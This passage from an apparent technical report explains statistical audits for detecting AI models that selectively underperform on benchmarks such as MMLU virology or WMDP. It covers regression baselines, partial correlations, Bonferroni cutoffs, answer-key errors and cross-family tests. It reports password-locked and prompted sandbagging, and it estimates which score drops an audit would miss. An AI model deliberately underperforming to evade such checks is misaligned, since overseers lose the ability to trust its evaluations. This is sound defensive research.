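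BenchPress becomes more accurate when it is given more of a model's scores. In another test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models, using only the scores of models released earlier and a few of the new model's own. The typical error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error on the hidden scores, because they counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 25 known scores, revealing ten puts ten zeros among the 25 errors, so the median is the third-smallest error on the 15 hidden scores. This way of counting explains much less of the improvement from one score to five.

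The conditional mean can predict at least as well as matrix completion, even for a table with many gaps. Smola compared it with two matrix-completion methods, Soft-Impute and a close relative, again using five benchmarks to predict the rest. On MMLU, the conditional mean had an R-squared of 0.919, against 0.900 for the better matrix-completion method. On the table pooled from nine leaderboards, which has only 31% of its scores filled in, the figures were 0.614 and 0.564, a difference that could be due to chance. On the early version of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, all three methods predicted poorly, and neither matrix-completion method differed reliably from the conditional mean.

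A newer approach fills gaps in real tables with a neural network trained on artificial ones. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) tested their network, MatrixFormer, on four of Smola's tables. With 15 benchmarks revealed, it predicted better than a form of ridge regression on the two tables with the most missing scores, but worse on MMLU and on a table of text-embedding models. An auditor who can run a full set of subject tests on every reference model has little reason to use anything more elaborate than regression.

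### Keeping the suspicious score out

If the suspicious score influences the prediction, the gap will look smaller than it is. In the invented biology and virology scores from the first section, a line fitted to the four honest models gives model E an expected score of 52. E fell 16 points short of that, eight times the typical miss of 2 points. If the auditor adds E to the reference set and fits the line again, the expected score falls to 47 and the gap shrinks to 11 points. The typical miss rises to about 6 points, partly because the line now fits the honest models less well. E's gap is then less than twice the typical miss, so the model no longer stands out. One model has much less influence on a reference set of hundreds.

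The low score can also affect the expected score if it is included in the estimate of the audited model's general ability. In the worked example, suppose the model is 1.0 standard deviation above average on each of nine other subjects. Its virology score of 55% is 0.42 standard deviations below average, so including it would lower the model's average from 1.0 to 0.86. With only two other subjects, the average would fall to 0.53. Using published totals carries the same risk, because a model's overall MMLU score already includes its virology score.

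Matrix completion needs particular care because it normally uses every score in the table. BenchPress would include the low virology score in the model's offset, then adjust the model's two numbers to fit that score. When least squares fits three numbers to 15 scores, each score's own residual shrinks by an average of 3/15, or a fifth. An auditor should therefore delete the target score from the audited model's row before fitting the pattern, then compare the prediction with the deleted score.

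The expected score will also be too low if it draws on an earlier release of the model whose score on the same subject was held down. BenchPress's predictions draw partly on similar models, since its errors rose when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the models whose results most closely matched those of the model they were predicting. An auditor can check for this problem by repeating the calculation without the developer's other models. This may reduce accuracy only slightly, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos found no clear increase in error when they removed all the other models from the same developer.

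## Do neighbouring subjects predict better than general ability alone?

General ability explains most of the variation in models' scores on a typical subject, and neighbouring subjects can improve the prediction a little. Subjects that share a topic do not always predict each other well, so it is better to choose neighbours whose scores have closely followed the target subject's across many models. With only a few models, this method can also pick poor neighbours.

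### Partial correlation

Virology and biology scores might correlate at 0.90 only because strong models do well on both. Partial correlation measures what the two subjects share beyond that. The analyst predicts each subject's scores from general ability, keeps the two sets of residuals and correlates them. Three ordinary correlations give the same answer:

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²))

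Here x and y are the two subjects and g is general ability. In the worked example from the previous section, virology correlates at 0.90 with biology and at 0.85 with the rest of the battery, and biology correlates at 0.88 with the rest. Using the rest of the battery as the measure of general ability, the partial correlation between virology and biology is

(0.90 − 0.85 × 0.88) / √((1 − 0.85²)(1 − 0.88²)) = 0.61

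Suppose law correlates at 0.80 with virology and at 0.93 with the rest of the battery. Its partial correlation with virology, controlling for the rest of the battery, is only 0.05. Biology's raw correlation with virology, 0.90, looks similar to law's, but biology scores improve the prediction of virology beyond what general ability provides, while law scores add almost nothing.

General ability alone explains 72% of the variance in virology scores. Biology explains 37% of the remaining 28%, a share equal to the square of its partial correlation with virology. Adding biology raises R-squared from 0.72 to 0.82 and lowers the residual standard deviation from 6.3 points to 5.0. Adding law would leave the residual standard deviation almost unchanged.

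Partial correlations are too low if the measure of general ability includes the two subjects being compared. If N subjects contribute equally to the first principal component and the analyst removes it, the average partial correlation must be −1/(N − 1) whatever the subjects are, which is −0.25 for five subjects. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) removed the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and found an average of −0.24, with seven of the ten correlations negative. The paper interprets this as a strong general factor with smaller groups of related benchmarks beneath it, but removing the component would produce about the same average without any groups.

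The individual pairs are more informative. MATH (competition problems) paired with GPQA (graduate science questions), GSM8K (school word problems) paired with HumanEval (programming tasks), and MMLU paired with nothing. The two mathematics tests, MATH and GSM8K, therefore ended up in different groups, though 19 models are too few for a firm conclusion. With 57 subjects, the forced average would be only about −0.02, and an auditor can avoid the problem by leaving both subjects out of the general score, as the worked example does.

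### How much is left after general ability

On many subjects, general ability predicts how models rank so well that neighbouring subjects can add little. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) compares models' rankings on each subject with their ranking on general ability. The two correlate above 0.98 for many subjects in biology, medicine, law, history, psychology and the social sciences. Rankings on a smaller group of subjects differ substantially from the general one, so predicting from general ability alone would give the wrong expected score in some cases.

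*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) looked for subject groupings in 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. Once the general factor was removed, answers to two questions from the same field were no more closely related than answers to two questions from different fields (the difference was 0.016 standard deviations).

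A simulation showed that separate abilities for each field would probably have been detectable in the data if they correlated at 0.8 or less. More closely related abilities could have gone unnoticed. This matters for an audit because neighbouring subjects often correlate above 0.8, and even at a correlation of 0.9, one ability leaves 19% of the variance in the other unexplained.

### One, five or ten subjects

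Smola measured how well a few MMLU subjects predict all the others. The last column converts the results for the chosen subjects into a typical prediction error, assuming models' scores on the target subject have a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Number of predictors | R-squared, chosen to cover the others | R-squared, random | R-squared, highest average correlation | Typical miss with the chosen subjects |
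|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.860 | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 0.919 | 0.890 | 0.875 | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 0.945 | 0.911 | 0.886 | 3.5 points |

One well-chosen subject is a good stand-in for general ability. The subjects with the highest average correlation are near-duplicates, with any five of them correlating at about 0.98. Adding nine more of them raises R-squared by only 0.026, while adding nine varied subjects raises it by 0.085. Averaging out chance errors would help in both cases, so most of the gain from varied subjects seems to come from real differences between subjects.

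Smola chose these five subjects to predict the whole test, so they are not necessarily the closest neighbours of any one target. For instance, professional psychology was the best stand-in for about half the subjects, but only compared with the other four chosen. A subject outside the five might have tracked some of that half more closely.

Smola also tried predicting a subject's score using only subjects outside its group. MMLU has four groups: science and mathematics, humanities, social sciences, and "other". Five subjects from outside the target's group still gave an R-squared of 0.90, compared with 0.92 when they could come from any group. For scores with a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical prediction error grows by less than half a point. But the groups are crude. MMLU puts virology under "other" and college biology under science, so an auditor predicting virology could still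 use biology.

The loss was much larger on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where R-squared fell from 0.74 to 0.56. Its groups are six benchmarks, and the tests within each share a format and scoring method as well as a subject. Choosing the outside tests by how well they predicted the missing group raised R-squared to 0.61.

### Neighbours by topic or by data

Raw correlations suggest that topic matters somewhat. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. Neither figure controls for general ability. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* adds that sparse data spread over several years push correlations up, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

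Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the two ways of defining a neighbour more directly, using BenchPress and their table of public scores. In one test, for each target benchmark, they hid every other benchmark that correlated with it at 0.85 or more and predicted the target's hidden scores again. The errors grew, and chance would produce a change this consistent less than once in a thousand tries.

In the other test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid every benchmark in the target's category, such as mathematics or coding. Across 43 benchmarks, the errors did not consistently rise or fall. The p-values were 0.83 for percentage errors and 0.73 for errors in points, so changes at least this large would be common even if hiding a category had no effect. They conclude that BenchPress relies on observed correlations and gains nothing from category labels.

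This supports choosing neighbours by data, but it does not show that topic is irrelevant. As Zeng and Papailiopoulos note, a null result can mean that the sample was too small. Their test is designed to detect a shift shared by most benchmarks, so it could miss a large effect on a few. Results for categories as broad as "coding" are also weak evidence about subjects as close as virology and microbiology. Other benchmarks can make up for a hidden category if they correlate strongly with the target, so topic may still matter when no such benchmarks are available.

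Choosing neighbours by their correlations can also mislead, because some correlations are based on very few models. In the same table, 127 of 132 benchmarks have a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, with at least one neighbour. GDPval, a test of professional work, correlates at 0.99 with WideSearch, a test of web research, but only five models have scores on both. If the true correlation were 0.7, a sample of five models could easily give anything from about −0.5 to 0.98. Picking the best of more than a hundred candidates makes a high correlation by chance very likely. The closest match for HealthBench, a medical test, was a long-document test with a correlation of −0.79, which would mean that models better at one are worse at the other.

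An auditor should therefore use partial correlations across a large reference set of models to choose neighbouring subjects before looking at the suspicious score. The auditor should then check that these neighbours improve predictions for honest models that weren't used to choose them. Topic can still help decide which subjects to try.

### A test with whole families held out

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran that last kind of check on psychological tasks. It gave 54 open models from 23 families text versions of 13 tests designed for people. The tests fall into five groups, including working memory, social reasoning and metacognition (judging one's own knowledge).

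One analysis held out one model family at a time and used the others to fit two predictions. The first predicted a model's score on a task from the first principal component of the other 12 tasks. The second also used the model's average on tasks from the same group, after removing the part that the first component explained. The second prediction's error was 3.0% lower, with a 95% interval from 5.9% higher to 6.0% lower.

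Of all 600,600 ways of sorting the 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes, 14.6% did at least as well as the psychological grouping. Grouping the tasks using only their correlations in the training families did not reliably help either. It reduced the error by 0.8%, with an interval from a 4.1% increase to an 11.7% reduction.

The first component explained only 39% of the variance in these scores, which left plenty of room for improvement. But correlations estimated from so few families are noisy, which may be why the data-driven groups failed. To see what their test could detect, Hou and colleagues simulated scores with groups about as distinct as they are in people. The comparison with random groupings picked out the true groups in 97 of 100 simulations, while the interval for the gain excluded zero in only 26. The wide interval is therefore weak evidence against groups, and the comparison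 with random groupings is stronger evidence. Hou and colleagues caution that the lack of a reliable advantage does not mean the psychological groups are equivalent to random ones. Their tasks measure behaviours such as resisting distraction, which may be organised differently from knowledge of academic subjects.

### Using both predictions

Neighbours' scores improve predictions on some tests but not others, so an auditor should calculate two expected scores. The general baseline uses only the model's average on subjects other than the target and its neighbours. The neighbour baseline uses both that average and the neighbours' scores.

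The table applies both to three invented models that all score 55% in virology, using the figures from the worked example. Biology and rest-of-battery scores are in standard deviations above or below average, and the table also gives each gap in residual standard deviations (SD).

| Model | Rest of battery | Biology | Expected from general baseline | Gap | Expected from neighbour baseline | Gap |
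|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +1.0 | +1.2 | 70% | −15 points (2.4 SD) | 73% | −18 points (3.5 SD) |
| Y | +1.0 | −0.5 | 70% | −15 points (2.4 SD) | 59% | −4 points (0.8 SD) |
| Z | 0.0 | +1.2 | 60% | −5 points (0.8 SD) | 70% | −15 points (2.9 SD) |

X scores below both baselines in virology, so its weakness there does not extend to biology. The gap is more striking against the neighbour baseline because that baseline is more precise.

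Y looks normal on the neighbour baseline only because its biology score is also low, at 2.9 residual standard deviations below what the rest of the battery predicts. Y's developer may have used little biology in training, or something may be lowering both scores. An auditor using only the neighbour baseline would have missed the problem.

Z has average general ability but is unusually good at biology, and its virology score of 55% is low by comparison. Extra biology training that left out viruses could produce this pattern, and so could deliberately lowering the virology score. The gap doesn't show up against the general baseline, because 55% is an ordinary score for a model of average ability.

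### Hazardous subjects

The studies above do not establish how much biology or chemistry scores improve predictions of hazardous knowledge. MMLU includes virology, but Smola's R-squared values pool the errors across many subjects, so the figure for virology alone could be well below 0.92. WMDP's questions are also more specialised than MMLU's exam questions, and scores on specialised tests may depend more on what a particular model was trained on.

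An evaluator could test this on models that have scores on both benchmarks. The evaluator would predict WMDP's biology score from general ability alone, then from general ability plus a few biology subjects, and then from general ability plus the same number of random subjects. If the biology subjects reduced the error on held-out models more than the random ones did, they would be worth using. The evaluator would need to choose the reference models carefully, because some developers deliberately remove or block hazardous knowledge. Including their models would weaken the correlation with ordinary biology and make biology look like a worse predictor than it is for an unrestricted model.

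## How large must the gap be before it counts?

An auditor who checks a model on all 57 MMLU subjects should ignore any shortfall smaller than about three residual standard deviations (SD), because honest models show smaller shortfalls too often. At this threshold, the check will miss many drops of less than about 17 points, even if the prediction is accurate.

### Luck and real differences

An honest model can fall short of its expected score because the questions happen to suit it badly, or because it really is weaker on the subject than its other scores imply. The first kind of error depends on the length of the test. If a model would get a share p of all possible questions right, its score on n randomly chosen ones has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). MMLU has 166 virology questions, so for a model that would get 60% right, the standard error is

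√(0.6 × 0.4 / 166) = 0.038, or 3.8 points

With the 1,534 questions in professional law, it would be only 1.3 points.

In the worked example, the residual SD for virology was 5.0 points. Luck with the questions could contribute an SD of 3.8 points. Independent errors add as squares, and 5.0² is about 3.8² + 3.3², so luck could explain more than half of the residual variance. The remaining SD of about 3.3 points would come mainly from real differences between honest models. The 3.8 is an upper limit because all the models answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers the expected score as well as the actual one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question to take advantage of this shared luck.

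The auditor should not add the 3.8 points of sampling error to the residual SD. The reference models took a test of the same length, so their residuals already include it. Counting it twice would raise the SD from 5.0 to 6.3 points and shrink the gap in the worked example from 3.5 SDs to 2.8. The SD needs adjusting only if the audited model takes a test of a different length. With only 50 virology questions, the sampling error would be 6.9 points and the residual SD about 7.7.

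Using the sampling error alone would be a worse mistake, because it leaves out the real differences and is often itself too low. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. A gap reported as three standard errors would then be only 1.2 to 1.8. One way to underestimate the standard error is to treat several answers to the same question as answers to separate questions.

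### Checking 57 subjects at once

If honest models' residuals follow a bell curve and are independent across subjects, an honest score falls more than 2 SDs below expectation 2.3% of the time. Over 57 subjects, that produces an average of 1.3 flags per honest model.

| Cutoff (residual SDs below expectation) | Flags per honest model | Honest models with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 73% |
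| 2.5 | 0.35 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 3.13 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

The threshold of 3.13 SDs comes from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false flag by the number of subjects. For a 5% risk and 57 subjects, that is 0.088% per subject, and a genuine score falls at least 3.13 SDs below the prediction about that often. The gap of 3.5 SDs in the worked example is above the threshold, so it counts.

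The correction has to cover every subject the auditor looked at, including those that turned out normal. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, applies the correction to all comparisons so that a user cannot correct for only the striking ones. It offers two alternatives to Bonferroni, both based on p-values (here, the chance that an honest model would fall at least as far short).

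Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 5%/57, the next with 5%/56, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cutoff. It has the same 5% risk of any false flag as Bonferroni and can catch slightly more low subjects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of flags that are false by comparing the k-th smallest p-value with k × 5%/57. It is more useful when several subjects may be low. If only one subject is low, all three methods use nearly the same cutoff.

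An auditor who names a single target subject before seeing the scores needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The cutoff is then 1.64 SDs for a 5% risk of a false flag, or 2.33 SDs for a 1% risk. For a list of four dangerous subjects, the cutoff rises to 2.24 SDs for a 5% risk.

Residuals are correlated across subjects. If an auditor predicts virology and biology scores from general ability alone, a model that scores below its prediction on one will often do so on the other. In the worked example, this correlation is 0.61. If the auditor also uses each subject's score to predict the other, the correlation becomes −0.61, because a low virology score lowers the expected biology score and makes the actual biology score look too high.

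These correlations affect how the flags are spread across models but not the average number of flags. When residuals are positively correlated, several flags tend to fall on the same model, and more models have none. The Bonferroni cutoff keeps the risk at or below 5% whatever the correlations are, as long as each residual follows a bell curve.

### Evidence from human exams

Testing organisations have used the same kind of check on people. Haberman (2008), in *Outliers in Assessments*, studied 31,001 people who took a 120-question exam from the Educational Testing Service. Haberman predicted each person's score on each of the four sections from their scores on the other three, using a regression fitted to everyone else. The aim was quality control, such as finding scanning errors or sections skipped by accident. Haberman suggested inspecting the answers of anyone whose residual was more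 than 4 SDs in either direction.

If the scores had followed a bell curve, at most 0.025% of people would have had a residual that large. The actual rate at each of the four sittings was between 0.34% and 0.47%, or 13 to 19 times that limit. The 10% of people who left any questions blank made up 74% of those with large residuals. Among people who answered everything, the rate was still 0.11%, more than four times the bell-curve limit.

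Haberman could not retrieve the original answer sheets, so nobody could check how many of these cases were processing errors. A large residual was a reason to investigate, but it did not identify the cause. *Statistical techniques for studying anomaly in test results* (He, Meadows and Black, 2018), a review for England's exam regulator, lists several innocent reasons for a low score. For example, a careless person may miss questions they could have answered, and an able one may read too much into an easy question.

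If models' residuals have similarly heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, the percentages in the table above are too low. An auditor can avoid relying on the bell curve by testing many honest models that are not in the reference set. The auditor records each model's largest shortfall across the 57 subjects, in residual SDs, and picks the cutoff that only 5% of these models exceed. This accounts for both heavy tails and correlated residuals, but it requires hundreds of unrelated models, because the top 5% of 30 models would be only one or two.

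A small reference set also needs a higher cutoff, because the prediction and the residual SD are uncertain. Haberman's method widens the SD for people whose other scores are unusual, then replaces the normal distribution with a t-distribution, which has heavier tails when there are few cases. With 30 reference models and two predictors, the cutoff for 57 subjects rises from 3.13 SDs to about 3.5.

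### Prediction intervals

A single residual SD can be misleading if some models are much harder to predict than others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that BenchPress's typical error differed about 40-fold between models in their table of public scores. The error was larger for weaker models, for models that do not reason before answering, and for models with few known scores. Pooling precise and imprecise predictions can give the combined errors heavy tails, even if each model's errors follow a bell curve.

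Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore trained a small neural network to estimate the size of each prediction's error, based on how much different prediction methods disagree and how much data the prediction rests on. The 20% of predictions with the smallest estimated errors had a median error of 1.8 points, compared with 4.6 for all predictions.

They then built intervals using conformal prediction, which relies on past errors instead of an assumed distribution. They divided each past error by its estimated size and found the value that 90% of these ratios stayed below. Multiplying that value by the estimated error of a new prediction gives the distance its 90% interval extends on either side.

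The table compares these intervals with those for a bell curve with the same median error, 4.6 points, which implies an SD of 6.8 points.

| Share of scores inside the interval | BenchPress interval | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | ±9.8 points | ±8.7 points |
| 90% | ±13.5 points | ±11.2 points |
| 95% | ±17.7 points | ±13.4 points |

The difference grows towards the extremes, where an auditor's cutoff lies. A score just below the 90% interval is not enough for a flag, because 5% of honest scores, or nearly 3 of every 57, fall below it if errors are equally likely in both directions. A cutoff for all 57 subjects must be low enough that only 1 honest score in 1,140 falls below it. To set that cutoff from past errors alone, an auditor would need at least 1,139 of them.

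### The smallest drop an audit will catch

A model that lowers its score by exactly the cutoff is flagged only half the time, because its ordinary residual is as likely to offset part of the drop as to add to it. To be flagged 80% of the time, the drop must exceed the cutoff by 0.84 residual SDs. With 57 subjects, the cutoff is 3.13 residual SDs, so the drop must be about 4 residual SDs.

The table converts this into points for three levels of accuracy. The 0.92 is Smola's R-squared for predicting an MMLU subject from five others. This gives a residual SD of 4.2 points if models' scores on a subject have an SD of 15, as assumed earlier. The last column treats BenchPress's errors as if they followed a bell curve, so the true figures are probably higher.

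| Rule | R-squared of 0.92 (SD 4.2) | Worked example (SD 5.0) | BenchPress (SD 6.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subject named in advance, 5% risk of a false flag | 11 points | 12 points | 17 points |
| One subject named in advance, 1% risk | 13 points | 16 points | 22 points |
| All 57 subjects, 5% risk overall | 17 points | 20 points | 27 points |

Researchers have produced some drops this large. Unlearning cut Zephyr-7B's score on hazardous biology questions by 36 points, and Llama-3-8B's economics score fell by 19 points when the model was told to do badly. But Taylor and colleagues required their password-locked models to drop by only 10 points on at least one test. With a residual SD of 4.2 points, a check of all 57 subjects would catch a 10-point drop only about 22% of the time.

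A weak model's expected score may be too close to chance to allow a large gap. On a four-option test, a model that hides everything it knows by guessing at random will score about 25%, so its score can drop by 17 points only if its expected score is at least 42%. To score much below 25%, it would have to pick wrong answers on purpose.

Longer tests can catch smaller drops, but only up to a point. If the worked example had four times as many virology questions, the smallest drop caught 80% of the time would fall from 20 points to 15. With unlimited questions, it would still be 13 points, because extra questions do not reduce the real differences between honest models, though better predictors might.

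### How likely a flag is to be right

A flag can be wrong most of the time even if the check rarely flags an honest model. Suppose that 1 model in 100 selectively underperforms, and that the check catches 80% of these models but also flags 7% of honest ones, as the 3-SD rule does over 57 subjects. In a group of 1,000 models:

- 10 underperform, and the check flags 8 of them.
- 990 are honest, and the check flags about 69 of them.

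Only 8 of the 77 flagged models are underperforming, so a flagged model has about a 10% chance of being one of them. That is ten times the chance before the test, which justifies a closer look but is far from proof. The chance also depends heavily on the share of all models that underperform, which nobody knows. If that share were 1 in 10, a flagged model would have a 56% chance of underperforming.

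Raising the cutoff to 4 SDs would make a flag more reliable, but heavy tails could undo most of this gain. The check would catch only 44% of the same underperformers. If residuals followed a bell curve, it would flag 2 of the 990 honest models, and a flagged model would have a 71% chance of being an underperformer. If extreme residuals were 15 times as common as a bell curve predicts, roughly the rate in the ETS exam, it would flag about 27 honest models, and the chance would fall to 14%.

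Naming the subject in advance helps more, at least if chance errors follow a bell curve. A 3-SD rule applied to one subject flags only about 1 of the 990 honest models. If 1 model in 100 underperforms on that subject and the rule catches 80% of them, a flagged model has an 86% chance of being an underperformer. All these figures count only chance errors as false alarms, so honest models with real gaps in their training data would add to the false alarms.

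### Faulty answer keys

MMLU's virology questions are a poor test of virology. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), experts checked 100 questions from each subject and found faults in 57 of the virology questions. In 33 of them the answer key was wrong. Most of the other faults were unclear questions, and a few questions had no correct answer or more than one. Because the experts checked 100 of the 166 virology questions, the share of faulty questions in the whole set could be between about 51% and 63%, allowing only for sampling error. Reviewers also disagreed on some questions, with an agreement score of 0.67, where 1 is perfect.

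No other subject had nearly as high a share of faulty questions. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.5% of all MMLU questions are faulty. They found faults in 25 of the 100 college chemistry questions, but in only 2 of the 100 they checked in college biology.

Ten leading models of the time scored between 55% and 60% on virology as a whole, but between 86% and 93% on the sound questions. An auditor who compared the overall virology scores directly with biology scores might wrongly suspect all ten models. A regression avoids this mistake because the reference models are graded with the same faulty answer key, which lowers the expected score too.

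The faulty key still makes a real drop harder to see. Suppose that a third of the keys are wrong, the other questions are sound, and a model's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. If the model truly knows a share A of the answers, its score will be

0.67 × A + 0.33 × (1 − A)/3

A model that hides 20 points of knowledge then scores only 11 points lower. With the worked example's figures for luck and real differences, the chance of catching it in a check of 57 subjects falls from 80% to about 30%. Removing the questions with wrong answer keys raises the chance only to about 65%, because luck affects the shorter test more.

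Wrong answer keys can also cause false alarms among strong models, especially if the auditor uses logits. By the same formula, a model that knows 90% of the answers scores 61% on virology, and one that knows 99% scores 66%. In logits, the second model scores far above the first on sound subjects but only slightly above it on virology. A straight line fitted to weaker models will therefore predict too high a virology score for the second model.

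If the reference set contains models that have memorised the faulty key, the expected score will be too high, and an honest model that has never seen the questions may appear to underperform. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found one model, built to judge other models' answers, that agreed with wrong keys 78% of the time, against 38% for similar models. They think it may have seen the test questions in training, or that its developer tuned it too closely to the test.

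Auditors can find many wrong answer keys without reviewing every question by hand. Land and Bikel looked for questions on which stronger models' answers differed from the key more often than weaker models' answers did. They tested 114 models on nearly 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. A strong model that weighed several other models' assessments judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions to have wrong keys. Switching to a newer benchmark does not always remove such errors. Land and Bikel found that later benchmarks had copied some of them, along with the questions, from older tests, including MMLU-Pro.

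## Do the correlations hold for new model families and newer models?

Correlations estimated from existing model families predict an unfamiliar family's MMLU scores almost as well as they predict other models' scores. On more varied collections of tests, predictions for an unfamiliar family often lose more accuracy. Predictions can also fail for newer models that are much stronger than those in the reference set.

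### Thousands of entries, few families

Many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tunes, which are existing models that someone has trained a little further. A fine-tune of Llama keeps most of Llama's knowledge and gaps, so a hundred of them add little evidence about how virology scores track biology scores in models generally.

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much evidence remains. If n models fall into families of m members each, they are worth about

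n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

unrelated models. Here ρ measures how alike the members of a family are, from 0 (no more alike than any two models) to 1 (identical). With 5,000 models in 50 families of 100 and a ρ of 0.5, the result is 99. For a correlation of 0.85, the typical chance error is then about 0.03, not the 0.004 that 5,000 unrelated models would give.

Related models also make the usual accuracy test too easy. In that test, an analyst sets aside a random tenth of the models and predicts their scores using correlations from the rest. Most of the models set aside are related to models in the reference set, so the test measures how well the correlations predict the scores of, for example, another Llama fine-tune. An auditor may need to judge a model that is unrelated to any in the reference set.

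### Leaving out a whole family

Smola ran a stricter test on eleven collections of scores. For each family with enough members, Smola estimated the correlations and chose five predictors without that family's scores, then used both to predict the family's other scores. The table compares the average R-squared over these families with the result of the usual test.

| Collection | Families left out in turn | R-squared, usual test | R-squared, unseen family |
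|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Open LLM Leaderboard | 8 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, second version | 9 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| MMLU, as run by HELM | 6 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Epoch AI's benchmark data | 11 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| MTEB (tests of text-embedding models) | 10 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| HELM Lite (a varied set of language tasks) | 6 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Early BenchPress table | 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On the leaderboard's MMLU scores, predictions become slightly less accurate. If scores have an SD of 15 points, the typical prediction error grows from 4.3 points to 4.8. When an auditor checks all 57 subjects, the smallest drop they would catch 80% of the time rises from about 17 points to 19.

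The loss is probably small because the prediction for each subject uses only five weights, shared by all the reference models, and five are too few to fit each family's quirks. The procedure also picked the same five subjects as predictors whichever family was left out.

Results for single families ranged from 0.81 for Solar to 0.96 for a group labelled "gpt", with Llama and Qwen both at 0.92 and Microsoft's Phi at 0.86. The "gpt" result is a poor guide to OpenAI's commercial models, because the leaderboard ranked open models and Smola sorted them by words in their names. The group probably consists of systems such as GPT-2 and GPT-J.

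A low R-squared for one family doesn't necessarily mean that its predictions miss by more points. R-squared depends on the size of the squared misses relative to the squared distances of the family's scores from the reference average. If a typical miss is 4 points, R-squared is 0.93 when the scores typically lie 15 points from that average, but only 0.80 when they lie 9 points away. An auditor should look at the size of the misses in points, which Smola does not report by family.

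Losses are likely to be larger on a new family today, for two reasons. First, as Smola points out, the test was easier than it looks because fine-tunes with uninformative names stayed in the reference set even when their family was supposed to be excluded. Second, the leaderboard's MMLU results have not changed since July 2024, so they cover no recent frontier model.

The size of the loss varied across the other collections. On HELM Lite, the typical miss grew from about half an SD to about four-fifths of one. HELM Lite has only about 90 models, so leaving out a developer removes a sizeable part of the data. On MTEB, the results differed greatly between families, with an R-squared of 0.32 for Jina AI's models and 0.87 for Minish Lab's.

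These averages are imprecise because each rests on a few families. In two collections not shown in the table, R-squared was 0.05 and 0.14 higher for unseen families than in the usual test. The difference is more likely to come from how the two tests weight models than from better predictions, since withholding relevant evidence is unlikely to improve them. The family test covers only the larger families and counts each one equally.

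### Why the BenchPress table looks unpredictable

The early BenchPress table gave almost no useful predictions. R-squared was −0.13 for Claude models and −0.26 for Llama models, so predicting the reference average on every benchmark would have worked better. The average R-squared was 0.05, the same as in the usual test, so unfamiliar families did not cause the poor predictions.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos nevertheless report a median error of 4.6 points for BenchPress, compared with 10.0 points for guessing each benchmark's average. Three differences between the tests help explain why the results differ.

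The first is the measure of error. The size of the largest misses strongly affects R-squared but not the median error. If nine of ten predictions miss by 4 points, the other misses by 50, and the scores have an SD of 15, the median error is 4 points but R-squared is −0.18.

The tables also differ. Smola used an early version with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos's main results come from a later version with 84 models, 133 benchmarks and nearly twice as many scores.

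Finally, BenchPress used more scores from each model than Smola did. Its main test hid half of a model's known scores and used the rest, about 15 on average. Smola used at most five, and often fewer because a model may have no score on some of the chosen benchmarks.

Smola attributes the poor result to correlations estimated from too few models with scores in common. When Smola estimated each correlation directly from the models that had both scores, R-squared in the usual test rose from 0.05 to 0.29, although chance could explain a rise of that size. Auditors avoid this problem if they run every test on every reference model, but not if they rely on developers' published scores. A small median error does not rule out false flags, because they come from rare large errors.

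### Predicting later models

A new model can differ from the reference models even if its developer is familiar. In one test, BenchPress predicted scores for 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, using earlier models. With five known scores, the median error was 4.8 points. The error for individual models ranged from 2.9 points for GPT-5 nano to 7.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The error did not clearly decline as the number of earlier models grew from 23 to 59.

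The test counted known scores as predictions with zero error, which lowers the measured error least for models with many scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the only three of the 27 models with more than 60 scores. With ten scores known, their errors were between 4.2 and 5.7 points, compared with an overall median of 2.6. An auditor should expect errors closer to theirs than to the median.

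Many of the target models were also closely related to some of the earlier models, as GPT-5.1 is to GPT-5, so the test covers new releases better than new families.

Recent models predict a new model's scores more accurately than older ones do. Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted their 84 models by release date and predicted the scores of the newest third from either the oldest third or the middle third, with three scores known for each model being predicted. The errors were lower with the middle third, and chance alone would produce a difference this consistent only about 0.2% of the time.

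It is less clear how much an auditor needs models from the same developer. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed them, the p-values were 0.011 for percentage errors and 0.094 for errors in points, against a threshold of 0.01. The first narrowly missed the threshold, so the test is weak evidence that a model's developer makes no difference. They also acknowledge that BenchPress cannot reliably predict the scores of a model whose profile resembles no other in the table. A new developer with an unusual training method could produce such a model.

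### When newer models are much stronger

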